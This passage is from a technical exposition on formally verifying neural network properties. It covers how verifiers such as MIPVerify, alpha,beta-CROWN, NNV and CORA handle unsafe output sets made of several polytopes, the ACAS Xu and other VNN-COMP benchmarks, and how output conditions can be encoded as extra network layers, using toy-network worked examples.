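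The paper reports how many labels the bounds eliminated for five MNIST networks at the same radius:

| Network and training | ReLUs | Possibly unstable | Labels eliminated | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained for linear certificates | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 46.33 |
| Small convolutional, trained for linear certificates | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 3.52 |
| Small convolutional, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 135.74 |
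| Two hidden layers, trained on attacks | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 3.69 |
| One hidden layer, trained for semidefinite certificates | 500 | 298 | 0.00 | 312.43 |

The numbers in the middle columns are averages per image. Tjeng and colleagues conclude that time depends more on the unstable ReLUs and the remaining labels than on the size of the network. The first and last rows support this, because the two networks have similar numbers of unstable ReLUs, yet the one without any eliminated labels took almost seven times as long. But the networks also differ in other ways. When the small convolutional design was trained and tested separately at radii 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the number of eliminated labels fell from 6.57 to 5.84, 4.57 and 2.67, while the mean times were 3.52, 7.32, 5.13 and 5.07 seconds. The search therefore did not consistently take longer when fewer labels were eliminated.

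When the paper appeared, MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest input change that alters a prediction, and it could handle a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs. Mixed-integer programming is now one of several verification methods. Marabou can pass a query to a commercial MILP solver, and α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks, taking the intermediate bounds from its own bound propagation.

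### One row per margin

Bound propagation needs no integer variables for the classes. It writes the margins as the product of a matrix and the vector of logits, with one row per competitor:

```
margin over class 2:  [ 1  -1   0 ]
margin over class 3:  [ 1   0  -1 ]
```

Multiplying this matrix by the weights of the last layer expresses the margins in terms of the hidden values:

y1 − y2 = −h1 + h2 + 0.5

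y1 − y3 = h1 − h2 + 1

The verifier can stop here and insert the intervals for h1 and h2, or continue multiplying back through the network until the margins depend only on the inputs. How far back it goes makes a large difference to the lower bounds, as the box of radius 0.2 around (1, 0) shows:

| Method | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract separate intervals for the logits | −1.1 | −0.6 |
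| Bound the margins from the hidden intervals | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Carry the margins back to the inputs | 0.1 | 0.6 |

In the top row, interval arithmetic puts y1 between 1.2 and 2.8 and y2 between 0.7 and 2.3, so y1 − y2 could be as low as 1.2 − 2.3 = −1.1. Even the exact logit intervals give a lower bound of only −0.7, so label affinity could not rule out class 2. In the middle row, h1 appears once in the margin, with coefficient −1, instead of separately in both logits. In the bottom row, x1 also cancels out, and the bounds are exact.

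With the matrix form, a graphics processor (GPU) can compute all the rows in the same multiplications, and the rows share the bounds on the hidden neurons. But each row uses the relaxation of an unstable ReLU differently. The margin over class 2 is low when h1 is high and h2 is low, so its row needs an upper bound on h1 and a lower bound on h2. The row for class 3 needs a lower bound on h1 and an upper bound on h2.

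For an unstable ReLU with input z, α·z is a valid lower bound for any α between 0 and 1. On the shifted box, the lower bound on the margin over class 2 is −0.2 with α = 0 for the second ReLU, 0.05 with α = 1, and 0.0625 with α = 0.875, which is the best possible with the triangle relaxation. α-CROWN, one of the methods behind α,β-CROWN, tunes these slopes by gradient ascent. The best slope may differ between classes, so each row can have its own.

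### Branching with several margins open

If some bounds are not positive, the verifier has to branch. A case closes only when the lower bound on every margin is positive, because a violation by any one class makes the query satisfiable. A margin with a positive bound in one case is also positive in every subcase, so the verifier can drop its row in those subcases.

The shifted box shows the steps if the verifier always uses 0 as the lower bound for an unstable ReLU:

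1. The bounds on the whole box are −0.2 for class 2 and 0.3 for class 3. The verifier drops class 3 and splits on the second ReLU.
2. In the active case, h2 equals x1 − x2, and the bound for class 2 rises to 0.05. The case closes.
3. In the inactive case, h2 is 0. The bound stays at −0.2 if the verifier ignores the condition that put it in this case, x1 − x2 ≤ 0.
4. The verifier adds β·(x1 − x2) to the expression for the margin, with β at least 0. Since x1 − x2 is not positive here, the sum is never above the margin, so its minimum is still a valid lower bound. With β = 0.875 it is 0.0625, and the case closes.

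The last step comes from β-CROWN, which tunes the multipliers together with the bounds on earlier layers and runs on GPUs. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021) report in *Beta-CROWN* that branch and bound with this method is up to three orders of magnitude faster than with linear programs, with fewer timeouts.

α,β-CROWN combines these tuned bounds with cutting planes. Its 2025 version added Clip-and-Verify, which removes the parts of a subproblem that the verifier can already prove. According to its developers in Kaulen and colleagues, this cut problem size and total running time by over 50% when they verified neural Lyapunov functions, which certify that a control system is stable. For a query over several classes, a part is safe to remove only if every margin is positive there. At radius 0.3 around (1, 0), for example, the verifier can discard all inputs with x2 below 0.25, because the margin over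 class 2 is positive there and the margin over class 3 is at least 0.4 everywhere.

The competition's robustness files contain the full disjunction, so α,β-CROWN must handle it in some way. Its developers do not explain how in their descriptions for the 2025 report or the report by Ladner and colleagues, nor do they say whether the classes share one search tree or each class has its own. The matrix form supports both designs, because a GPU can process either a batch of cases with all their rows or a batch of case-class pairs.

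### One query or many

Both approaches give the same verdict when they finish, because splitting by class is exact, but neither is always faster.

The joint query is no tighter than separate queries. A row in the margin matrix gives the same bound as a separate query for that class if the row has its own slopes and both use the same hidden bounds. A separate query can give a tighter bound by using y2 ≥ y1 to tighten the hidden bounds, as Ehlers's method does. The mixed-integer encoding of m is looser still, as seen in the value of 2.175.

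The main advantage of the joint query is shared work, but it also has a drawback. Suppose the bias of class 3 in the toy network is −0.5 instead of −1, so the two competitors are symmetric. On the shifted box, with 0 again as the lower bound for unstable ReLUs, both margins start at −0.2. With separate queries, each class needs the whole box and two subcases, which come from splitting on the second ReLU for class 2 and on the first for class 3. That makes six cases with one margin each.

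If a joint search splits on the second ReLU first, it closes the inactive case for both classes. It closes the active case for class 2 but not class 3, so it splits that case on the first ReLU and closes both subcases. The joint search visits five cases and computes eight margin bounds, while the separate queries visit six cases and compute six bounds. The joint search is therefore faster if most of the time goes into updating hidden bounds for each case, and slower if most of it goes into carrying the rows back through the network.

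In the example, the split that helped with class 2 did not improve the bound on class 3 in the active case. With many open classes, a joint search chooses either splits that compromise between them or splits that suit the hardest class, and the other rows go through the same splits until they close. Separate trees let each class have its own splits.

Memory grows with the number of rows. The TinyImageNet network in VNN-COMP has 9,408 inputs and 199 competing classes, so one case has 199 × 9,408 input coefficients, which take up about 7.5 MB in 32-bit format. A batch of 1,000 such cases would need 7.5 GB for these coefficients alone, and the GPU that α,β-CROWN used in 2026 had 24 GB. If the initial bounds leave only three classes, the same batch needs about 0.1 GB. Dropping proved classes early therefore saves memory in the joint query too.

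Early stopping favours the joint query when a violation exists. A single negative margin on a real input ends the search, and the verifier can always continue with the case that has the lowest bound over all classes. A class-by-class run may use its whole time limit on a class that is hard to prove and never reach a later class with an easy violation. After a timeout, however, a class-by-class run leaves a list of proved classes. A joint search can give the same list only if it records which classes still have an open case.

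The measurements do not settle whether it is better to solve the classes together or separately. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) describe proving a property with several "or" clauses in a single procedure as an advantage of formalism over the separate queries used for Reluplex, but add that the conversion does not make the problem easier. None of the papers discussed here runs the same verifier on the same instances with the classes together and apart and everything else equal. Guo and colleagues come closest in their experiment with MIPVerify, but their version also dropped labels before the solver started, so its speed-ups do not isolate the effect of taking one class at a time.

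## Unsafe output sets made of several polytopes

In an untargeted robustness query, each competing class contributes one atom, so the unsafe set is a union of half-spaces. Other properties count an output as unsafe only if several atoms hold at once. The general form is a union of K polytopes:

Q = {y : A_1·y ≤ b_1} ∪ … ∪ {y : A_K·y ≤ b_K}

Each row of a matrix A_k, with the matching entry of b_k, is one atom. Q is an "or" of "and"s, which is called disjunctive normal form (DNF). The query therefore splits into K conjunctive queries, one for each polytope, just as an untargeted query splits by class. The atoms of each polytope stay together in one query.

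### Atoms that are reachable only separately

For the toy network at radius 0.5 around (1, 0), let the unsafe set be the single polytope "y2 ≥ y1 and y3 ≥ y1", where classes 2 and 3 both score at least as high as class 1. Each atom is reachable on its own. The input (1, 0.5) gives the logits (2, 2.5, 0), so class 2 is ahead of class 1, and (1, −0.5) gives (2, 0.5, 2), so class 3 ties with class 1. A user who checks the atoms separately gets two SAT answers and may conclude that the property fails.

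It actually holds, because the two margins always have the same sum:

(y1 − y2) + (y1 − y3) = (0.5 + h2 − h1) + (1 + h1 − h2) = 1.5

Neither margin is positive in the polytope, so their sum would be at most 0. No input, inside or outside the box, can satisfy both atoms.

As with targeted queries, one unreachable atom rules out the whole polytope, but the polytope may still be unreachable even if each atom is reachable on its own. The "SAT ReLU" benchmark in VNN-COMP shows why. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, each instance turns a random logical formula into a network with two outputs. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some input with only 0s and 1s gives y1 ≥ 1, and any input containing another value makes y2 positive. The unsafe set is therefore "y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0". Without the second atom, fractional inputs would be accepted as truth values, and without the first, any assignment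 of 0s and 1s would be a counterexample.

### Adding inequalities to prove a polytope unreachable

The argument with the two margins works for any polytope. Each atom can be written as g_i(y) ≤ 0, where g_i is a linear expression. If every atom holds, the weighted sum w_1·g_1(y) + … + w_n·g_n(y) is also at most 0 for any weights w_i ≥ 0. So if the verifier can show that, for some choice of weights, this sum is positive for every input in P, the polytope is unreachable. Bound propagation can bound the sum from below as it would a single margin.

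The weights don't need to be exact. With weight 1 on the first margin and w on the second, where w is between 0 and 1, the smallest value of the sum at radius 0.5 is 2w − 0.5, so any w above 0.25 gives a proof. With w = 0, the verifier bounds the first margin alone and gets −0.5, which is too low for a proof. A verifier can search for good weights by gradient ascent, as α-CROWN does for its slopes.

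Suitable weights always exist if the set of reachable outputs is convex, closed and bounded and does not meet the polytope, because a plane then separates the two sets. A ReLU network's reachable outputs often do not form a convex set. Fix x1 of the toy network at 0.5, let x2 range from −1 to 1, and let the unsafe polytope be "y2 ≥ 0.7 and y3 ≥ 0.2". The first atom holds only if x2 ≥ 0.1 and the second only if x2 ≤ −0.1, so the polytope is unreachable. But the inputs (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) give the logits (1.5, 2.5, −1) and (1.5, −0.5, 2), whose midpoint, (1.5, 1, 0.5), lies in the polytope. A weighted sum that is positive at both outputs would also be positive at their midpoint, but it cannot be positive inside the polytope, so no suitable weights exist.

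Branching at x2 = 0 solves the problem. In the left half of the region y2 is at most 0.5, and in the right half y3 is at most 0, so one atom fails throughout each half. In a robustness query, branch and bound can close a case once every margin has a positive bound. With general polytopes, it needs a positive bound on at least one atom, or one weighted sum of atoms, from each polytope.

### Intersecting the output set with the polytope

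Some verifiers compute the set of reachable outputs and then test whether it intersects the unsafe set. nnenum and NNV, which both entered VNN-COMP 2026, do this with star sets. A star set contains every point that can be written as a fixed centre plus a weighted sum of fixed direction vectors, where the weights satisfy a set of linear inequalities.

For the toy network at radius 0.5, the weights are a and b, both between −0.5 and 0.5, and the input is (1 + a, b). Since both ReLUs stay active, the output set is:

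y1 = 2 + 2a, y2 = 1.5 + 2a + 2b, y3 = 1 + 2a − 2b

To intersect it with "y2 ≥ y1 and y3 ≥ y1", the verifier substitutes these formulas into the atoms, which become b ≥ 0.25 and b ≤ −0.5. A linear programming solver finds that no weights satisfy both. By Farkas's lemma, a system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some non-negative combination of them gives a contradiction. Here the sum of the two atoms gives 1.5 ≤ 0. The two methods therefore use the same proof, except that here the linear solver finds the weights of the combination.

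If the polytope is reachable, the intersection describes all the violating inputs. For the single atom y2 ≥ y1, the intersection is the part of the box with x2 ≥ 0.25. In a description that Ladner and colleagues include, NNV's developers say the tool can construct the complete set of counterexamples this way when it uses exact sets.

No single star set can describe both phases of an unstable ReLU exactly, so an exact method splits the set in two at each unstable ReLU and tests every resulting piece against every polytope. An approximate method keeps one larger set. *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for the tool NNV, explains that if the approximate set overlaps the unsafe region, the result is "unknown", and the user can switch to exact star sets, which are slower but give a definite answer. In the example with x1 fixed at 0.5, every convex approximation contains the point (1.5, 1,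 0.5), so the result must be "unknown". The exact output set consists of three line segments, none of which touches the polytope.

### Using the unsafe set to shrink the input region

The verifier CORA also encloses the output set, using zonotopes, which resemble star sets but only limit each weight to an interval. Ladner and colleagues write that in CORA "a specification-driven input refinement procedure iteratively encloses the set of unsafe inputs". This procedure works backward from the assumption that the output is unsafe, computes which inputs could produce such an output, and discards the rest of the region.

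The idea can be followed by hand with triangle relaxations instead of zonotopes. Take the toy network on the box of radius 0.4 around (0.3, 0), where both ReLUs are unstable, and the polytope y2 ≥ y1:

1. The relaxation shows that y1 − y2 is at least 0.3125·x1 − 1.6875·x2 + 0.156. An unsafe output needs this bound to be at most 0. Since x1 is at least −0.1, x2 must be at least 0.074, and the verifier discards everything below that.
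2. On the smaller box, the sum x1 + x2 ranges from −0.026 to 1.1 instead of −0.5 to 1.1. The relaxation is tighter, and the same calculation now requires x2 ≥ 0.239.
3. The first ReLU is now always active, so the bound becomes 0.5 − 2·x2, and x2 must be at least 0.25.

The remaining box is less than a fifth the size of the original, and the verifier has not split on any neuron. The box contains all the violations, including (0.3, 0.3), so an attack can search a much smaller region.

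With several polytopes, the verifier has to shrink the input box separately for each one. For the polytope y3 ≥ y1, the first round leaves only inputs with x2 at most −0.37, and the second round leaves nothing, which proves that polytope unreachable. If the verifier applied the cuts for both polytopes to the same copy of the box, it would discard the real violations by class 2.

α,β-CROWN's Clip-and-Verify also shrinks the region left to search. According to its developers' description in Kaulen and colleagues, it does this both when the verifier splits on inputs and when it splits on neurons, and it also tightens the bounds on intermediate layers.

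### The ACAS Xu properties

The ten standard properties of the ACAS Xu networks cover most of the forms that Q can take. In VNN-COMP, properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 to one network each, which makes 186 instances. The specification tool CAISAR numbers the advisories from 0 to 4: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. According to Sheikhi and Bak, a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The networks issue the advisory with the lowest score.

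| Property | Requirement in its input region | Unsafe set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 1 polytope with 1 atom |
| 2 | "clear of conflict" never has the highest score | 1 polytope with 4 atoms |
| 3, 4 | the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 1 polytope with 4 atoms |
| 5, 6, 9, 10 | the advisory is always one named advisory | 4 polytopes with 1 atom each |
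| 7 | the advisory is never a strong turn | 2 polytopes with 3 atoms each |
| 8 | the advisory is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 3 polytopes with 2 atoms each |

MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* multiplies all scores by −1, so it lists the same properties with "highest" and "lowest" swapped. Its version of property 1 requires a score of at least −1,500.

#### One atom and a change of scale

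Property 1 concerns a distant intruder that is much slower than the aircraft itself. Its negation is a single atom, but the threshold must be converted from a score to a raw network output. In CAISAR's specification, a score equals the raw output multiplied by 373.95, plus 7.52. The limit of 1,500 corresponds to a raw output of about 3.9911, so the query is Y0 > 3.9911.

If the author writes Y0 > 1500 instead, the verifier searches for a score above about 561,000. It will almost certainly return UNSAT, even for a network that violates the intended property.

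#### One polytope

Property 2 covers the same encounters and requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst choice. Here the property itself is a negated "and", so its negation is the "and":

```
(assert (and (<= Y1 Y0) (<= Y2 Y0) (<= Y3 Y0) (<= Y4 Y0)))
```

The verifier can prove the polytope unreachable by finding weights that add up to 1 for which the weighted average of the other four scores is above the score of "clear of conflict" throughout the region. No single advisory has to score higher than "clear of conflict" everywhere in the region. MathWorks' run verified the property on 4 networks, found violations on 39 and timed out on 2. The violations are less serious than they sound, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

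Property 3 covers an intruder directly ahead and approaching. The unsafe polytope has the same shape with the inequalities reversed, because a violation now means that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. The NNV tutorial gives a quick test for this property, in which "clear of conflict" is never chosen if its lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the other scores. The test is correct but stricter than necessary. The lower bound only needs to exceed the upper bound of one other score, since that advisory then always scores lower than "clear of conflict".

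#### Two forbidden advisories

Property 7 requires that the network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. Either strong turn violates it, so the unsafe set is a union of two polytopes:

```
(assert (or
  (and (<= Y3 Y0) (<= Y3 Y1) (<= Y3 Y2) (<= Y3 Y4))
  (and (<= Y4 Y0) (<= Y4 Y1) (<= Y4 Y2) (<= Y4 Y3))))
```

Deleting the last atom of each polytope, which compares the two strong turns with each other, enlarges each polytope but leaves their union unchanged, for the same reason that the pairwise and targeted forms of an untargeted query are equivalent.

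#### Two permitted advisories

For property 8 the previous advisory was "weak left" and the vertical separation is large, and the network may advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left". CAISAR defines an advisory as minimal if its score is at most every other score, so the property holds when advisory 0 or advisory 1 is minimal. Negating this gives an "and" of two "or"s:

(y0 > y1 or y0 > y2 or y0 > y3 or y0 > y4) and (y1 > y0 or y1 > y2 or y1 > y3 or y1 > y4)

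To turn this into DNF, we choose one atom from each bracket in every possible way, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 conjunctions. Three of them are enough:

```
(assert (or
  (and (< Y2 Y0) (< Y2 Y1))
  (and (< Y3 Y0) (< Y3 Y1))
  (and (< Y4 Y0) (< Y4 Y1))))
```

Each of these three is among the 16, since it comes from choosing the same forbidden advisory in both brackets. It remains to show that every output in the other 13 also lies in one of the three:

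- The conjunction "y0 > y1 and y1 > y0" is impossible.
- In six conjunctions, one atom compares the two permitted advisories and the other involves a forbidden one. An example is "y0 > y1 and y1 > y3". Then y3 is below y1 and therefore also below y0, so the output lies in the polytope for advisory 3.
- The last six name two different forbidden advisories, as in "y0 > y2 and y1 > y3". Whichever of the two has the lower score is below both y0 and y1, so the output lies in that advisory's polytope. If they tie, either one will do.

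The network for property 8 does violate it, and the counterexample confirmed a discrepancy that had already appeared in simulations.

### Any set of permitted labels

The same reduction works for any classifier. Let S be the set of permitted labels and F the set of forbidden ones, and suppose again that the classifier predicts the label with the highest logit. The property requires that some permitted label have a logit at least as high as every other label's.

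1. This is true exactly when the highest logit in S is at least the highest logit in F.
2. It is false exactly when some label f in F scores higher than the highest logit in S.
3. A logit is higher than the highest in S exactly when it is higher than all of them.

The unsafe set is therefore the union, over all f in F, of the polytopes "y_f > y_s for every s in S". It has one polytope for each forbidden label, and each polytope has one atom for each permitted label. If only one label is permitted, this is the ordinary robustness condition with m − 1 atoms, except that ties do not count as violations. If only one label is forbidden, it is the targeted query.

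The reduction in the number of conjunctions grows quickly with the number of permitted labels. For m classes and s permitted labels, plain expansion of the negation gives (m − 1)^s conjunctions. If a digit image may be labelled 1 or 7, plain expansion gives 81 conjunctions, and the reduced form has eight, each a polytope with two atoms. If a network with 1,000 classes may output any of ten dog breeds, plain expansion gives about 10^30 conjunctions, and the reduced form has 990.

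This set cannot be written as a union of fewer polytopes. For each forbidden label, take the output in which that label scores 1, every permitted label scores 0 and every other forbidden label scores −2. All these outputs are unsafe. The average of any two of them is safe, because their two forbidden labels score −0.5 each while the permitted labels still score 0. A polytope contains the average of any two of its points, so no polytope inside the unsafe set can contain two of these outputs, and the union needs at least one polytope for each forbidden label.

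Splitting the input region into cells and showing that the network predicts one permitted label throughout each cell cannot prove such a property where two permitted labels meet. In the toy network at radius 0.4, suppose classes 1 and 2 are both acceptable. The predicted label switches between them at x2 = 0.25, so no cell that extends to both sides of that line has a single label, however small it is. The unsafe polytope "y3 > y1 and y3 > y2" avoids this problem. Class 1 beats class 3 by at least 0.2 throughout the box, so the first atom, y3 > y1, is already unreachable.

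### Several boxes in the input region

The input region of ACAS Xu property 6 is also a union. It covers intruders at least 12,000 feet away and not roughly ahead, so the angle to the intruder lies between −π and −0.7 or between 0.7 and π, which gives two boxes. The unsafe set has four polytopes, one for each advisory other than "clear of conflict". A verifier that accepts only conjunctive queries therefore has to solve eight, one for each pair of box and polytope.

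A single box with angles from −π to π could replace the two boxes. An UNSAT result on the larger box proves the property on both original boxes. But the larger box also includes intruders directly ahead, which the property does not cover, so a counterexample from that region does not disprove the property.

In property 6, both boxes share the same unsafe set. The "NN4Sys" benchmark includes learned database indexes, for which, according to Ladner and colleagues, the specification is a list of input intervals, each with its own output interval. Here the author must keep every box together with its own condition. A toy version has two requirements, with x2 between −0.2 and 0.2:

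- if x1 is between 0.8 and 1, then y1 must be between 1.5 and 2.1
- if x1 is between 1 and 1.2, then y1 must be between 1.9 and 2.5

Both hold because y1 = 2·x1. The correct negation has four conjunctions, two for each box, one for y1 too low and one for y1 too high. If the author instead writes one "or" over the boxes and a separate "or" over the four output conditions, the verifier can combine the second box with the upper limit of the first. It returns (1.2, 0), where y1 = 2.4 is above the first box's limit of 2.1 but acceptable for that input.

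### How the number of polytopes grows

An "and" of n clauses, each an "or" of w atoms, expands into w^n conjunctions. Property 8 and its generalisation avoid this growth, but some natural properties cannot. Two conditions on the k highest-scoring labels illustrate the difference.

#### The top-k set stays the same

The properties Afzal and colleagues consider include top-k robustness, which requires the k highest-scoring labels to stay the same, though their order may change. In their example, the network classifies an MNIST image as a 7 and, after a small change, as a 9. The two highest-scoring labels are 7 and 9 in both cases, so the changed image violates ordinary robustness but not top-2 robustness.

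The set of top k labels stays the same if every label in it outscores every label outside it. With m labels, this condition is an "and" of k·(m − k) atoms, so its negation is an "or" of the same number of atoms, each comparing two logits. The negation has 16 disjuncts for the top two of ten digits and 4,975 for the top five of 1,000 classes, about five times as many as for ordinary robustness with 1,000 classes.

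A network can be robust in the ordinary sense without being top-k robust. The toy network always predicts class 1 within radius 0.2, so it is robust in the ordinary sense. But its two highest-scoring classes change from 1 and 2 on the reference input to 1 and 3 on the input (1, −0.2), where the logits are (2, 1.1, 1.4), so it is not top-2 robust.

#### The true label stays in the top k

The other condition requires only that the true label c remain among the k highest. It fails when at least k other labels score as high as c. In DNF, this needs one conjunction for every possible group of k competitors, stating that all of them reach c's score. The number of groups is the binomial coefficient "m − 1 choose k". For k = 1 this is the usual m − 1. For the toy network with k = 2, there is only one group, and it gives the polytope "y2 ≥ y1 and y3 ≥ y1" from the start of this section. For 1,000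 classes and k = 5, the number is

(999 · 998 · 997 · 996 · 995) / 120 = 8,209,039,793,949

or about 8.2 trillion conjunctions of five atoms each. At one byte per conjunction, the file would take up more than 8 terabytes.

No other choice of polytopes gives a shorter list. Each group of k competitors has an output in which those competitors score 1, label c scores 0 and all other labels score −2. In the average of two such outputs, only labels in both groups score above c. There are fewer than k of those, so the average is safe. As before, this means no polytope inside the unsafe set can contain two of these outputs.

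The condition grows large when written in DNF, but other forms of it stay small. The mixed-integer encoding with a margin limit M_t for each competitor needs 999 class variables and a single constraint that at least k of them, rather than at least one, be 1. Bound propagation can also remove most competitors first. If the bounds prove that all but 12 competitors score below c, 792 groups of five are left to check. If four or fewer competitors remain, the property is proved.

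Proving a stricter property may also be enough. Suppose the true label c is one of the five highest-scoring labels on the reference input. If c leaves the top five on another input, at least five labels score at least as high as c, and at most four of them come from the original top five. At least one must therefore come from the other 995 labels. If the verifier proves that none of those 995 labels can reach c's score, c stays in the top five. A violation of the stricter property does not necessarily violate the original one, because c may still rank second when one of the 995 labels scores above it.

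#### At least one bounding box

The YOLO benchmark in VNN-COMP has a similar structure. Its network is a small version of an object detector that divides an image into 13 × 13 cells and predicts five bounding boxes in each, 845 in total. For every allowed change to the image, at least one box must still detect the same object with a confidence score above a threshold.

The property has the form "for every input there is a box". Because the list of boxes is finite, "there is" can be written as an "or" over the boxes, so the query needs no alternation of quantifiers. The negated property requires every box to fail. A box fails if its confidence score is too low or another class scores at least as high as the right one, so the negation is an "and" of "or"s.

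Ladner and colleagues describe the property in words and give no formula, so the exact size of the DNF depends on how the file defines a detection. The network produces 25 numbers for each box. If four are coordinates, one is the confidence score and 20 are class scores, each box can fail in 20 ways. With three candidate boxes the DNF has 20³ = 8,000 conjunctions, and with ten it has about 10 trillion. If a detection depends only on the confidence score, each box can fail in one way, and the negation is a single polytope.

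A verifier that branches on the clauses does not need to write out the DNF. If it refutes all 20 ways one box can fail, it has proved the property in 20 checks, regardless of the other boxes. If no single box detects the object throughout the region, it can split the region and look for a reliable box in each part. Many verifiers cannot do this with an arbitrary formula. Afzal and colleagues note that most are optimised for output conditions that are either a plain "or" or a plain "and" of atoms, although the VNN-LIB format allows any combination. They add that fast attacks such as PGD cannot always handle the more complex conditions directly. They therefore build the formula into the network as extra layers.

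### Curved and approximate unsafe sets

Some unsafe sets have curved boundaries, so a union of polytopes, which has flat sides, cannot represent them exactly. For example, a limit on the Euclidean distance between two outputs gives a circle or a sphere, and a threshold on softmax confidence gives a curved surface. The user can approximate the true set with polytopes, but has to choose whether the approximation may include some safe outputs or leave out some unsafe ones.

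| Replacement for the true unsafe set | If UNSAT | If SAT |
|---|---|---|
| a larger set that contains it | the property holds | the user must check the input against the true set |
| a smaller set inside it | no proof, because the part left out may be reachable | the input is a real counterexample |

Suppose the unsafe outputs of the toy network are the points (y1, y2) within 0.5 of (1.5, 2.3). For inputs in the region of radius 0.2 around (1, 0), the closest output is 0.64 from (1.5, 2.3), so the property holds. The simplest larger set is the square around the disc, with y1 between 1 and 2 and y2 between 1.8 and 2.8. Using this square as the unsafe set gives a false alarm, because the input (0.975, 0.2) produces the point (1.95, 1.85), which is inside the square but outside the disc.

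Adding the atom y1 − y2 ≤ −0.09, which every point in the disc satisfies, cuts off the corner of the square and removes the false alarm. Since y1 − y2 is at least 0.1 everywhere in the input box, the new polytope is unreachable and the property is proved. To find real violations, the user can instead take a square that fits inside the disc, with both coordinates within 0.35 of the centre. At radius 0.4, the input (0.875, 0.4) gives (1.75, 2.05), which lies in this smaller square and is therefore a real violation.

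Afzal and colleagues handle confidence thresholds with a linear replacement for softmax that in effect enlarges the unsafe set, so a proof that the network avoids the larger set also holds for the original. The top-five shortcut also enlarges the unsafe set.

The same logic applies when a tool simplifies the network and leaves Q unchanged. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz remove connections from a network so that the smaller network can still produce every output of the original. An UNSAT answer for the smaller network therefore also holds for the original. In one of their examples, the original network always outputs 0, while the simplified one can output up to 2, so the query y ≥ 5 is unsatisfiable for both. The query y ≥ 1 is satisfiable only for the simplified network, and running the original on the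 returned input shows that the violation is not real. The tool then restores some of the connections and tries again. Used with the verifier Marabou, this procedure cut running time by 15.7% on average.

A user can refine an unsafe set in the same way, by adding an atom that cuts off each false alarm, as with the corner of the square. Ostrovsky and colleagues' procedure is guaranteed to end, because after finitely many steps it has restored the whole original network. Refining an approximation of a disc has no such guarantee, because no finite number of flat sides reproduces a disc exactly. If the network's outputs stay some distance away from the disc, enough well-placed atoms will separate the two. If the outputs come arbitrarily close without entering the disc, the refinement may continue forever, and the user must accept a slightly larger unsafe set or leave the question open.

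## Building the output condition into the network

If a verifier accepts only simple output conditions, the user can build a complicated condition into the network by appending layers that compute a single number from the outputs. The query then tests only that number. The original weights stay the same, and the verifier treats the new layers like any others.

Bunel and colleagues point out that linear and max-pooling layers can express any Boolean formula over linear inequalities. A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of its inputs. If each inequality has the form "expression > 0", an "or" holds when the largest expression is positive, and an "and" holds when the smallest is. Max-pooling can also find the smallest value, because min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b). Applying these rules from the innermost bracket outwards gives one output that is positive exactly when the condition holds.

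For the toy network's robustness property, this output is the smaller of the two margins, y1 − y2 and y1 − y3. At radius 0.2 its minimum is 0.1, which proves the property. At radius 0.4 its minimum is −0.3, at the counterexample (1, 0.4).

A verifier that supports only ReLUs can handle a maximum through the identity max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). Each step merges two values, so finding the smallest of 999 margins takes ten rounds.

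### Adding up ReLUs

A sum of ReLUs handles any number of inequalities in one layer. Suppose the inequalities are g_1 ≤ 0, …, g_n ≤ 0, and let

s = ReLU(g_1) + … + ReLU(g_n)

No term can be negative, so s is 0 if all the inequalities hold and positive otherwise. The same layer can therefore test an "and" of conditions g_i ≤ 0, by checking s = 0, or an "or" of conditions g_i > 0, by checking s > 0.

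Take the polytope "y2 ≥ y1 and y3 ≥ y1" at radius 0.5 around (1, 0). Its inequalities are y1 − y2 ≤ 0 and y1 − y3 ≤ 0, so

s = ReLU(0.5 − 2·x2) + ReLU(1 + 2·x2)

For x2 up to 0.25, both terms are active and s = 1.5. Above 0.25, the first term is 0 and s = 1 + 2·x2, which is greater than 1.5. The query "s ≤ 0" is therefore unsatisfiable, and the polytope is unreachable.

Bound propagation can find this proof too. The second ReLU is always active in this box, and the first has the lower bound α·(0.5 − 2·x2) for any slope α between 0 and 1. With these bounds, s is at least 1.5·α, so any positive slope completes the proof, but a slope of 0 does not. The slopes serve the same purpose as the weights that combine the atoms of a polytope into one sum.

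### Mixing "and" with "or"

The sum alone cannot handle a union of polytopes. For each polytope, s = 0 means that the output is inside it, but an "or" layer adds up signals for which a high value means "true", so that one true signal is enough to raise the total. Feeding the sums directly into an "or" layer would therefore count every polytope that the output avoids as one that it has entered.

Afzal and colleagues solve this with a flip, ReLU(b − s), where s is the signal and b is a constant. The flipped signal equals b when s is 0 and drops to 0 once s reaches b. When s is between 0 and b, the output is outside the polytope but the flipped signal is still positive. Some error of this kind is unavoidable because s is 0 throughout the polytope and a ReLU network is continuous, so a flipped signal that is positive at s = 0 is also positive for small enough s.

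To control the error, they choose a small number η and read every signal against η instead of 0. An "and" signal counts as true if it is at most η, and an "or" signal counts as true if it is at least η. They build the signals as follows:

- For an atom g ≤ 0, the "and" signal is g + η and the "or" signal is η − g.
- For an "and" of k parts, the signal is the sum of ReLU((1 + 1/k)·η − p) over the parts, where p is the part's "or" signal.
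- For an "or" of k parts, the signal is the sum of ReLU(2η − p) over the parts, where p is the part's "and" signal.

The constants ensure that a true formula always gives a true signal. If all k parts of an "and" are true, each p is at least η, each term is at most η/k, and the sum is at most η. If one part of an "or" is true, its p is at most η, so that term alone is at least η.

As an example, require the four-class version of the toy network to predict class 1 or class 2 at radius 0.4. The unsafe set is

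(y3 ≥ y1 and y3 ≥ y2) or (y4 ≥ y1 and y4 ≥ y2)

With η = 0.01, the layers work like this:

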